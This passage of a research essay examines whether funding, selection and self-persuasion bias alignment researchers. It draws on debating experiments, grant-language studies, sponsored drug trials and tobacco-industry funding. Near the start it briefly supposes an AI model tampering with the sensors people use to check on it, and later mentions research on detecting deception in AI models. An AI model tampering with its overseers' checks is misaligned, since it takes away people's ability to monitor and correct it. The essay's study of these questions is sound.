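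He doesn't think selection explains everything. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that a model could tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds how to do without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She comes up with her reasons afterwards. This is problem choice aided by motivated reasoning, and it could happen to someone with a guaranteed income.

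Wentworth assumes that most alignment researchers work on easy problems. He explains why they do, and recommends recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc to form a community mostly separate from the current field. But he concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones to work on, and several of the best comments start from that possibility.

Leo Gao replied that most work in every field is bad, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. Gao estimated that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, are useless for building general AI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth answered that he was worried about the bad work being the most successful at attracting attention and imitators, not about the amount of it. Gao pointed out that this had also been true of machine learning, where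 researchers long looked down on simply making models bigger and hardly noticed some of the papers that now look most important.

This is a good reply because it shows that a field can succeed despite a poor selection process, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence. People eventually accepted bigger models because they worked, whereas a method for aligning superintelligence may not be shown to work until people have to rely on it.

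A critic who reviewed *The Field of AI Alignment* called much of the supposed streetlighting "correct prioritization by tractability". Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so a researcher who refuses to leave a hard problem may be stuck on an irrelevant one. On this view, Alice was right to leave and Bob was right to stay. Another reader added that if powerful systems are less than about five years away, it makes sense to work on methods that suit today's models, because developers would not have time to adopt others.

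Other commenters disputed who or what does the selecting. Wentworth blamed recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which he said brings in undergraduates without the technical background to make progress on the hard problems. A reply on behalf of MATS, a fellowship for new safety researchers, said undergraduates made up only about 20% of its recent intake. Another commenter said that when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered the theoretical approach, more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that the approach itself was doomed. That would drive out people like Alice without any involvement from funders. But one junior researcher did blame money, saying that short grants, which require visible progress, had delayed a decision to stop grinding out papers.

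### How noisy is the sieve?

A funder can select for optimism only if its decisions correlate with applicants' optimism. Suppose it scores every applicant and funds those above a cutoff, and let ρ be the correlation between applicants' optimism and their scores. The entrants' average becomes *T* + ρ·*s*·λ(*z*), where *z* is now the cutoff on the funder's scores. If the funder takes the top quarter in the earlier example, the average is 49 with a perfect correlation, as before, about 36 with a correlation of 0.3, and stays at 30 with no correlation.

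Nobody has measured ρ for alignment funding, but there is some evidence about how consistently experts judge safety proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) set out to test whether AI models could judge these proposals, and first had to measure how far people agree. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

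Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time overall, and agreement reached 68% only for judgments in which a researcher still felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of these pairs, and nearly all the other models did no better than chance.

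The 53% is a better guide to grant review than the 77%, because a funder has to decide on every application, including those nobody feels strongly about. If scores follow a bell curve, 53% agreement implies a correlation of only about 0.1 between two reviewers. One reviewer's score could then correlate at most about 0.3 with any quality that affects all reviewers alike, as an applicant's optimism might. In the worked example, this would limit the error from a single reviewer's decision to about 6 points instead of 19.

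That is a rough calculation, and real reviewers may well be more consistent. The researchers were comparing proposals that one model had written in answer to the same question, and these probably differ less than real applications do. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes for each, which a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* thought was too little to form a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues had a model classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. It attributed 17% to someone misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% to giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty.

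In the same study, five models judged which proposal in each pair a competent two-person team was more likely to finish in four months. The researchers tended to prefer the other proposal, which counts against the idea that reviewers reward easy work. The correlations ranged from −0.29 to −0.42 in the paper's chart, though its text gives them as roughly −0.2. But these researchers were judging ideas and did not have to justify a budget. Bob's advantage over Alice appears only later, when a funder looks at what each has produced. Being able to finish a project is also different from believing that alignment is solvable.

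Admission to the field looks noisy too. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, which made about 120 offers. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares applicants' scores on an optional test of research judgment with mentors' choices. In a random pair of one applicant the mentors ranked and one they didn't, the ranked applicant had the higher test score about 63% of the time. A composite score for research skill, technical ability and soft skills did no better, and the two scores were almost unrelated.

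Neither score measures opinions about tractability, but the composite reduces the research-skills score of applicants whose experience is distant from the mentors' topics to 60% of its value, which favours people already working on established problems. Because only one applicant in eighteen gets an offer, even a correlation of 0.1 between scores and optimism would raise the average in the worked example from 30 to 33.

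Noisy selection can still produce a large error for two reasons. First, careers pass through several stages of selection, such as a fellowship, a grant, a renewal and a job. If the correlation is 0.3 and each stage admits a quarter of the candidates, the average belief is about 36 after one stage and about 41 after two. Second, people select themselves before any funder sees them, and they know their own opinions. When someone doesn't apply because they think alignment is hopeless, that selection has almost no noise, so the decision to apply may matter more than anything a grantmaker does.

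### Telling the four routes apart

A single study could largely separate the effects of selection, self-persuasion, problem choice and strategic statement. A funder would ask every applicant for a confidential estimate of tractability before deciding whom to fund, then ask all of them again two years later, including those it rejected and those who left the field.

Selection would appear as a difference in belief between funded and rejected applicants before any funding was paid. In the original example, the funded applicants would start at about 49 and the rejected ones at about 24. To detect people who selected themselves out, the study would also need to include some who considered applying and decided against it.

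Self-persuasion would appear as a change in the same individuals' beliefs after they were funded. If the funded group's average rose from 49 to 55 while the rejected group's stayed at 24, selection could not account for the 6-point rise. The sample would have to keep people who leave, because if Alice's answers dropped out, the average would rise without anyone having changed their mind.

Because reviewers' judgments are noisy, applicants just above and just below the cutoff differ mostly by luck. Their beliefs should therefore be similar at the start, and a gap that opened later would probably be due to the grant. But the grant might have changed recipients' minds honestly, by paying for two years of work in which they learned something. Learning could make people more or less hopeful, whereas self-persuasion should move them towards whatever they had to argue. This difference is easier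 to test in an experiment than in a real field.

Problem choice would show up as a change in what people call alignment. To detect it, the study could ask researchers about "alignment" and also about one fixed task, such as supervising a system that outperforms the best human experts at everything. If researchers became more hopeful about alignment over the years but not about the fixed task, the word would probably have come to mean something easier.

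The study could check whether applicants tailor their stated beliefs to the funder by comparing their confidential estimates with their applications. This would work only if applicants trusted that the estimates were confidential. With so few funders in the field, a cautious applicant might give the funder the same answer twice and appear sincere. It would therefore be better for an independent body to collect the estimates and keep them from the funder.

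## Experiments: whether being paid to argue a case changes what people believe

If researchers grow more hopeful about a method while a grant pays them to develop it, they may have persuaded themselves, or they may have learned something from the work. An experimenter can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people a side to argue. The two groups then start with similar beliefs on average, so any later difference between them probably comes from the side they argued.

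The experimenter also has to find out what people really think rather than what it suits them to say. Experimenters usually do this by asking in private and paying for accuracy, so that anyone who exaggerates can expect to lose money.

### Debaters who don't choose their side

At a competitive debating tournament, the organisers announce a motion, randomly assign each team to argue for or against it, and give the teams 15 minutes to prepare without research. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) used four of these tournaments as an experiment. Two took place in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019, and the other two, run from Amsterdam and London, took place online during the pandemic. In all, 473 debaters from 58 countries completed 4,854 surveys about 19 motions. Most were students, and on average they had been debating for more than two years.

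Debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, after preparing for each debate, and after the hour-long debate but before the judges announced a result. For the motion that freedom of movement in the EU was regrettable, one question was how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 opinion survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. If true, this helped the side in favour of the motion. Another was how likely that side was to win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Leaving out the debater's own room meant that the answer reflected the strength of the case and not the debater's skill. Debaters also divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

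For the two questions about likelihood, accurate answers improved a debater's chance of a cash prize. If a debater gave a statement a probability of *r*, the chance of winning was

1 − (*R* − *r*)²

where *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Suppose a debater privately thinks a statement is 70% likely. Reporting 70% gives a 91% chance of the prize if the statement is true and 51% if it is false, or 79% overall. Exaggerating to 90% changes those chances to 99% and 19%, or 75% overall. Honesty pays best, but a moderate exaggeration costs little.

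Before the debaters knew the motion, those who would argue for it and those who would argue against it gave matching answers. After 15 minutes of preparation, those about to argue for the motion thought the facts that favoured it were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win in other rooms. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference in charitable giving was too small to distinguish from chance. Adjudicators at the online tournaments, who had no side to argue, answered the same factual questions, and their average fell between the two groups'. Having to argue a case therefore probably moved a debater only three or four points from a neutral view.

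Hearing the other side did not undo the effect. After an hour of debate, debaters could think of 3.5 opposing arguments on average, up from 2.8, but the gap in factual beliefs was still 5.1 points. The gap in confidence was 7.9 points, compared with 6.9 beforehand, though Schwardmann and colleagues measured it after the debate only at the online tournaments. Neither gap changed by a statistically significant amount. When the online debaters answered factual questions again on the second day, about four fifths of the post-debate gap remained, although they had argued other motions in between.

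The online tournaments also tested whether a larger reward for accuracy would reduce the bias, by randomly offering a prize of €5 or €50. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but that drop could have been due to chance. The test was weaker than the tenfold increase suggests, because adjudicators had about a 69% chance of winning the prize and debaters about 65%, so even with €50 at stake the bias cost a debater about €2. People with much more to lose from being wrong might try harder to be accurate.

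Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a gap of 4.1 points on factual beliefs, against 10.0 for the rest, but they were just as biased about which side had the better case. The debating community evidently had this bias despite knowing about it. The adjudicators, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted gaps of 10.5 points for factual beliefs and 7.7 for confidence at the online tournaments, and the actual gaps were 7.8 and 7.2.

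The size of the effect varied widely by topic. For a motion on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average of 7 points, while for a few motions there was no gap or it was reversed. We therefore can't apply that average to beliefs about alignment.

### People with money or a client at stake

Schwardmann and van der Weele, in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2017; final version 2019), tested whether people start to believe a pitch before they make it. In their main experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing an "employer", face to face, that they had come in the top two of their group. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, with a prize for accuracy. Those expecting an interview gave an average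 of 62%, and the others gave 58%.

That difference was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant without one unusually modest participant. But a second experiment with 400 people produced a larger difference, 61% against 54%.

The same researchers then tested whether the extra confidence made candidates more convincing to employers. They gave each candidate a hint about the test result that was wrong a quarter of the time, so some became more confident by luck alone. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate of the candidate by about a third of a point. A grant applicant who believes in the proposal may likewise be more convincing than one who is pretending, in which case funders would unintentionally reward self-persuasion.

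Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment in which people had to persuade others in writing, and found a much smaller effect, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Participants could also look for information about their own performance, and those who expected to persuade others searched in ways that tended to bring flattering news. Alignment researchers could do something similar when they choose which tests to run on their own method.

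In a bargaining experiment reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave 94 people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Participants guessed what a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and then negotiated a settlement in pairs, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Half of the pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony, and the other half learned them only after reading it and making their guesses.

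The gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's guesses was about $25,500 wider when both people knew their roles before reading than when they learned them afterwards. The judge had awarded only $30,560. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that this design rests on the idea that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made. If this is right, researchers who settled their views on alignment before anyone paid them should be less prone to bias than those who were already funded when they first studied the problem.

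Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and again found that pairs who knew their roles early were less likely to settle. But the effect was much smaller. The difference in guesses about the judge fell from 0.93 standard deviations in the original to 0.39. Hippel and Hoeppner considered the replication a success, even though their statistical analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect on settlement.

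Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five cases in which the rules had no clear answer. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", which may have made them more wary of bias. But the cases were hypothetical, and nobody paid them for accuracy.

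In a further experiment, 112 members of the public played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. Everyone read the same information. The agents then valued the company privately and earned a $3 bonus if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $0.1 million, but their average valuation was $4.2 million below the experts'.

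Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some whatever reward the client chose to give. This made no significant difference to the bias in private valuations, and agents on a flat fee were biased too. With only 56 agents across six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. Still, the result suggests that a fixed salary doesn't guarantee independent judgment, because working for one side may be enough to bias it. All the agents had also seen their client's valuation before giving their own, and some may have started from that number.

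Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche tested the effect of money more directly in one of the experiments that Schwardmann and colleagues review. Financial advisers who earned a commission for recommending a particular investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves than advisers who earned none. The experiment had only 99 participants, but they were deciding about their own money and had no reason to keep promoting the investment.

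Paying people more to argue a case may not make them believe it more. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a boring task and then paid them to tell someone else it was enjoyable. According to the same review, students who received $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher, on a scale from −5 to 5, than those who received nothing. Students who received $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. Psychologists often explain this by saying that someone with $20 can attribute the lie to the money, while someone with $1 needs another reason and finds it by deciding that the task wasn't so bad. On this account, a researcher who took a pay cut to work on alignment would be more prone to self-persuasion than a contractor who regards it as a well-paid job. The experiment was small and did not reward honest answers, so it only weakly supports this prediction.

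The laboratory effects in the review average 0.87 standard deviations, nearly five times the 0.18 average across the debating study's three measures. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may prefer striking results and that laboratory researchers may choose topics likely to produce them. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to effects outside the laboratory, though it reflects only 15 minutes of preparation.

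### Is it bias or honest updating?

Many apparent cases of motivated reasoning could be people reasoning correctly from different starting points. Suppose a study reports that a method for detecting deception in AI models does not work, and that such studies are right 80% of the time. A researcher who was 90% sure that the method works should still think it 69% likely to work, and so conclude that the study is probably wrong. One who began at 50% should drop to 20% and conclude that the study is probably right. Both would be following the rules of probability, even though they would seem to be judging the study by whether they liked its result. Experimenters cannot distinguish this from bias if they only compare how believers and sceptics rate the same evidence.

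Overconfidence can also be an honest mistake. As Schwardmann and van der Weele discuss, the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed that most people can rationally consider themselves better than average. Suppose half of all drivers are good and never crash, while the other half are bad and have a 50% chance of crashing each year. After one year, three quarters of drivers have a clean record, and each of them can correctly calculate a two-thirds chance of being a good driver. Most drivers would then have good reason to think they are probably better than average.

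This objection doesn't apply when experimenters give everyone the same evidence and vary only the motive. Schwardmann and van der Weele's two groups took the same test and differed only in whether they expected an interview. The bargainers read the same 27 pages, and the debaters began the tournament with the same beliefs on average.

The psychologist Ben Tappin and colleagues raised a related problem with experiments that assign people a position: participants may assume that the experimenter chose the position because it is sound, in which case it is reasonable for them to believe it a little more. Debaters know that the organisers assign sides at random, so they can't learn anything about the motion from the side they get. Only 19% of the debaters guessed something close to the purpose of the research, and excluding them did not shrink the effect.

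These experiments show that having a side to argue can change private beliefs, but it is harder to tell whether wanting to believe is the cause. While preparing, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounted for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. Someone who lists reasons for one side because the task requires it, and then forgets that the list is lopsided, can end up biased without wanting a particular answer. The interview experiment is better evidence of a motive because candidates gave their estimates before they had to say anything, though they may already have been thinking about what to say.

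Which explanation is right makes little difference to how far to trust a funded researcher, but it matters more for correcting the bias, since a lopsided list of arguments can be balanced. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students negotiate the motorcycle case and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own position first. The average gap between the two sides' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. But the instructions also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than they expect, and told defendants the opposite, so some participants may have adjusted their predictions accordingly. In the researchers' earlier work, telling participants about the bias had made no difference, because they expected their opponents to have it but thought they were immune.

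### From a debating round to a research career

No published experiment seems to have tested self-persuasion in scientists applying for grants. An experimenter could easily run one by randomly assigning alignment researchers to write the case for or against funding a method, then paying them for accurate private forecasts of how the method will do in an upcoming test. Until someone does, any inference from debaters to alignment researchers depends on how their situations differ.

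Grant applicants choose what to argue, and most presumably believe in their proposal already. Selection can explain that belief, which leaves less room for self-persuasion at the start. But applicants can't attribute their position to the organisers, as debaters can, so they may find it harder to give up later. In alignment, self-persuasion might therefore mainly keep researchers hopeful about a method after it has produced poor results. None of these experiments measured that, since no participant had to decide whether to abandon a position they had chosen.

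Arguing a case for years should have more effect than preparing it for 15 minutes. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) develops a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often fail to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Schwardmann and colleagues cite some evidence from long careers, in research showing that financial advisers put their own savings into the poorly performing funds they earn commissions for selling. Self-persuasion could explain this, but so could selection, if people who already liked such funds were more likely to become advisers.

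A long career also brings knowledge, which should weaken self-persuasion. An alignment researcher may watch a method fail dozens of times, while the debaters had no chance to test their claims. Such experience helps more when the failures are clear. Babcock and colleagues argue that lawyers rarely learn from experience that they are biased, because few cases reach trial and a lawyer who loses can blame the judge. Self-persuasion should therefore be stronger among researchers who work on aligning superintelligence, who may wait years for a decisive test, than among those who work on current models, who often learn within days whether a technique worked.

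Alignment researchers may care more about being right than debaters do. A debater who misjudged a motion risked missing out on a modest cash prize, while many alignment researchers believe a mistake could contribute to a catastrophe. This belief gives them a strong reason to be careful. But one researcher's private opinion rarely decides what a company builds, and the personal loss from giving up a research programme is much more immediate.

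Applicants also spend most of their working lives doing research, and a proposal may take only a few weeks. Lab employees may never write a proposal, but that doesn't necessarily protect them from bias if Moore and colleagues are right that working for one side is enough to cause it. The evidence for that claim, however, comes from a single session with strangers.

Self-persuasion can make people more pessimistic or more optimistic, depending on the case they argue. An applicant who spends years telling a frightened donor that AI could kill everyone may become more afraid, while a lab employee may become less afraid after years of explaining why the next model is safe to release. The usual application presents alignment as hard but the applicant's own method as promising. Arguing this probably gives applicants too much faith in their method, with no clear effect on their view of alignment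 as a whole.

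## Interviews, grant texts and trial results: how funding shows in other sciences

Besides running experiments on self-persuasion, researchers have interviewed scientists about their grant applications, counted the words in those applications, and compared studies by who paid for them. In an interview, scientists can admit to writing something they didn't believe, but they can't report talking themselves into a belief if they didn't notice doing it. The text of an application shows what the writer claimed, but not whether they believed it. Comparing studies by sponsor can show that funding and conclusions are correlated, but the comparison alone doesn't explain why.

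### What academics admit

In the mid-2010s, British research councils required applicants to describe how their work might benefit people outside universities, and the Australian Research Council asked for something similar. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2017) draws on interviews with 50 academics about these "impact" statements. They worked at two research-intensive universities, one in each country, and most were mid-career or later.

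Many academics said that they or their colleagues exaggerated the possible impact of their research. The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research* quotes a British professor on these claims: "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes." An Australian law professor thought that anyone too ethical to embellish would be in trouble with their head of department.

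This is an example of strategic statement. *Instrumentalism and epistemic responsibility* (Chubb, 2017), a doctoral thesis based on the same interviews, suggests that many academics regarded the impact statement as separate from the research, so embellishing it did not feel like scientific dishonesty. People who see a claim as separate from their research have little need to believe it. An alignment researcher would find it harder to separate the two, because the claim that a method could help make AI safe is usually the whole reason for the project.

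The pressure to exaggerate was greatest in fields where practical benefits were remote, such as pure mathematics, theoretical physics and literature. Academics in health and engineering mostly found the question easy to answer. If alignment follows the same pattern, theorists will exaggerate more than people who test current models.

These interviews can't show how common exaggeration is. Some academics described their own applications, but others described ones they had reviewed. Chubb acknowledges that some may have been venting to a sympathetic listener, and notes that some misunderstood the British councils' rules, which called for potential benefits rather than a forecast.

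Reviewers knew about the exaggeration. One said that some applicants "write something that I don't believe", and another trusted fellow academics to see through the embellishment. But if reviewers discount every claim, they also discount the honest ones, and a truthful applicant looks worse than those who exaggerate.

### What applications say

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, analysed the summaries of 901,717 successful applications from 1985 to 2020 to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They looked for adjectives whose frequency had changed, then read sample sentences to see how applicants used them. They counted an adjective as promotional if the writer could have dropped it, or used a more neutral one, without losing information. They found 139 adjectives that were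 often promotional, including "novel", "critical" and "stellar".

Of these words, 130 became more common and nine became less common. The share of abstracts with at least one of them rose from 72% to 97%. Longer abstracts alone would raise that share, so the words' frequency is a better measure. It rose from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words, or from two or three to about five in a typical 400-word abstract.

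The list includes "alarming", "dire" and "devastating" as well as "promising" and "transformative". Medical applicants, like alignment researchers, need a problem that is both serious and solvable. But more hype does not necessarily mean more confidence. "Important" and "major" became rarer while "critical" and "key" became more common, so an applicant who called a project critical in 2020 may have meant no more than one who called it important in 1985.

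Funders use the same words. In a second 2022 paper, also called *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, Millar and colleagues searched 16,495 NIH calls for applications and found all but one of the 139 adjectives. The adjectives' overall frequency rose by 41% between 1992 and 2020, and for 55 of them the trend in calls was correlated with the trend in applications. The correlation is weak evidence of copying, since any two things that rise over the same years will be correlated, and nobody matched individual calls with the applications they received. Still, the NIH scores applications on "significance" and "innovation", so applicants who use such language may be responding to the scoring criteria.

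Because the NIH archive contains only successful applications, it can't show whether hype helps win funding. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) draws on the full text of more than 11,000 funded and rejected applications. Most were submitted to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of medical research, and the rest to the NIH by one American university. At Novo Nordisk, promotional words made up 1.02% of the funded applications and 0.98% of the rejected ones, a difference of about one word in an application of average length.

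Qiu and colleagues found that each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of funding, after adjusting for the applicant's record, age and other factors. A full percentage point would double the usual amount, but a more typical difference of one standard deviation corresponds to a rise from about 17% to just under 20% in a Novo Nordisk applicant's chance of success.

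Even that small advantage may not come from the words. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, found that applications with more promotional words combined earlier research in more unusual ways, a common measure of novelty. When funded, these applications led to papers in more highly cited journals. Applicants may therefore use stronger words because they have more original ideas. But journal editors might also respond to promotional language, so where a paper is published isn't an independent check on its quality.

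Grant language could also affect what applicants believe. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* cites an estimate that biomedical researchers spend 20 to 34 days drafting each application, and suggests that they may reuse the wording in their papers. The debaters in the self-persuasion experiments changed their beliefs after 15 minutes of preparation. But counting words can't show whether a month of drafting has a larger effect, because applicants can write the same sentence whether or not they believe it.

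### What sponsored trials report

Medicine has the best evidence that funding affects published conclusions, because companies and independent bodies often test the same kinds of product. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It combines 75 papers, and *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that these papers compared more than 8,000 trials.

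Lundh and colleagues' 2017 review, which appears to be the latest version, found that studies with a company sponsor were 1.27 times as likely as others to show that the company's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 company studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Newer data fit the pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials paid for entirely by industry favoured the sponsor, against 80% of those where industry shared the cost.

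Company studies looked no worse on the usual checks of method, and they were better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies. This figure comes from only six papers, but it suggests that some of the bias enters when researchers interpret their data.

An innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) tested this by comparing trials of the same pairs of drugs under different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

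Across 509 published trials of psychiatric drugs, a drug's average advantage over a placebo or the weakest treatment in the trial was 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship by the drug's maker added 0.17, an increase of 49%. Sponsored drugs also did better partly because companies tested better drugs and chose weaker competitors, so simple comparisons by sponsor mix the effects of these choices with the effect of sponsorship itself.

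Oostrom found little sign that companies had rigged the trials. Doses, trial lengths and patients were mostly similar whoever paid, although companies could have influenced things that nobody recorded. The effect seems to have arisen mainly because companies were less likely to publish trials in which their drug did badly. By Oostrom's rough estimates, unpublished trials could explain between half and nine tenths of the effect. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

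The best-measured effect of money on a scientific literature may hardly involve anyone's beliefs. Scientists could run honest trials and report them accurately to a sponsor, which then decided what the public saw. An AI company can also decide what the public sees of its employees' alignment research.

Independent scientists have their own reasons to report success. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits from these cholesterol drugs in animal studies that industry had not paid for. One possible reason is that academics need publishable results, whereas companies need accurate ones to decide whether to fund expensive human trials. The company-funded studies still had favourable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 cases compared with 21 of 28.

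Funders other than companies also interfere. Buckley (2022), in *Stakeholder controls and conflicts in research funding and publication*, discusses a survey in which 18% of 104 medical authors said a funder had tried to influence publication. Most of the cases involved government agencies or grants from mixed sources, and none involved industry alone. But the survey did not record how many authors had received industry money, so it can't show which kind of funder interferes most.

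### When experts have to judge

Claims about superintelligence have more in common with expert advice than with trial results. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines*, a 2020 review of 21 studies, covers guidelines, drug advisory committees, opinion pieces and literature reviews. Documents by people with financial ties to the maker of a drug or device were 1.26 times as likely to recommend it. For opinion pieces alone the figure was 2.62, with a plausible range of 0.91 to 7.55, so the true effect could be very large or absent.

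Studies of particular products show the same pattern. In *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention*, every analysis sponsored by a drug company found the company's statin good value. Such analyses depend on modelling assumptions that leave room for judgment. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* reports that three of the four reviews sponsored by makers of artificial sweeteners had favourable results about sweetened drinks and weight, compared with one of the 23 reviews without industry sponsors. Four sponsored reviews are too few to estimate the size of that gap reliably.

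Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials* describes research in which lead investigators' personal ties to drug companies were associated with positive results, even after accounting for who funded the trial. The ties could have changed the investigators' judgment, or companies could have sought ties with investigators who already liked their products.

A profession can have a similar effect to a payment. One study covered by the 2020 Cochrane review examined 12 guidelines and found that panels that included radiologists were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. If the effect is real, a guaranteed income would not make alignment researchers neutral, because their standing and the value of their skills would still depend on alignment being worth working on.

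### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH calls for research on particular topics to estimate how readily scientists change subject, and found that even a small change took a great deal of money. In the 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference in topic, required four times the funds, or about $1 million more a year. This suggests that funders cannot easily reshape a field through problem choice alone.

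Scientists mostly applied to funding calls that were already close to their work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call affected whether a scientist applied roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. The size of the award mattered much less. A new funding priority will therefore mainly attract people who already work on something similar, and will affect who applies more than what researchers choose to study.

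Alignment researchers may be easier to redirect to new topics. The scientists Myers studied had careers, and often laboratories, built around their subjects, while a newcomer on a six-month alignment grant would give up little by switching. If people become harder to redirect as they specialise, funders will have most influence over topics when they pay for fellowships and first projects, and that influence may last for decades. Myers also found that targeted grants might attract more productive scientists, which could more than offset the extra cost of redirecting people.

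### The tobacco comparison

In 1954, American cigarette companies placed a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with scientists who protected public health. They also set up a research fund, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), most of the fund's money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Those in charge of funding, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on other things, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the science was good, and a researcher could have taken the money for years without lying or changing their mind. The companies could still show a jury the list of universities they had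 supported.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' funding of academia can serve the same four purposes: improving the companies' image, influencing universities, steering researchers' questions and finding sympathetic academics. As evidence, they report that from 2015 to 2019 only one NeurIPS workshop on ethics or fairness had no organiser with current or recent ties to a big technology company. That workshop was about financial services, and its organisers included four heads of AI at large banks. Abdalla and Abdalla also point out that Google dismissed critical research by a campaign group because Oracle, a rival, had funded the group. Critics make the same argument against research that Google funds.

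Abdalla and Abdalla concede that their comparison with the tobacco industry is imperfect, and that they chose it partly to make use of readers' disgust at tobacco money. They don't claim to prove intent, which was revealed in the tobacco case only through lawsuits. A more serious weakness is that ties and sponsorships show only that companies could influence research, not that they did. Many machine learning experts work for a few large companies, so most workshops would probably have an organiser with such ties even if the companies had no interest in steering the workshops. A stronger test would compare the conclusions of researchers with and without company money, as the medical studies do.

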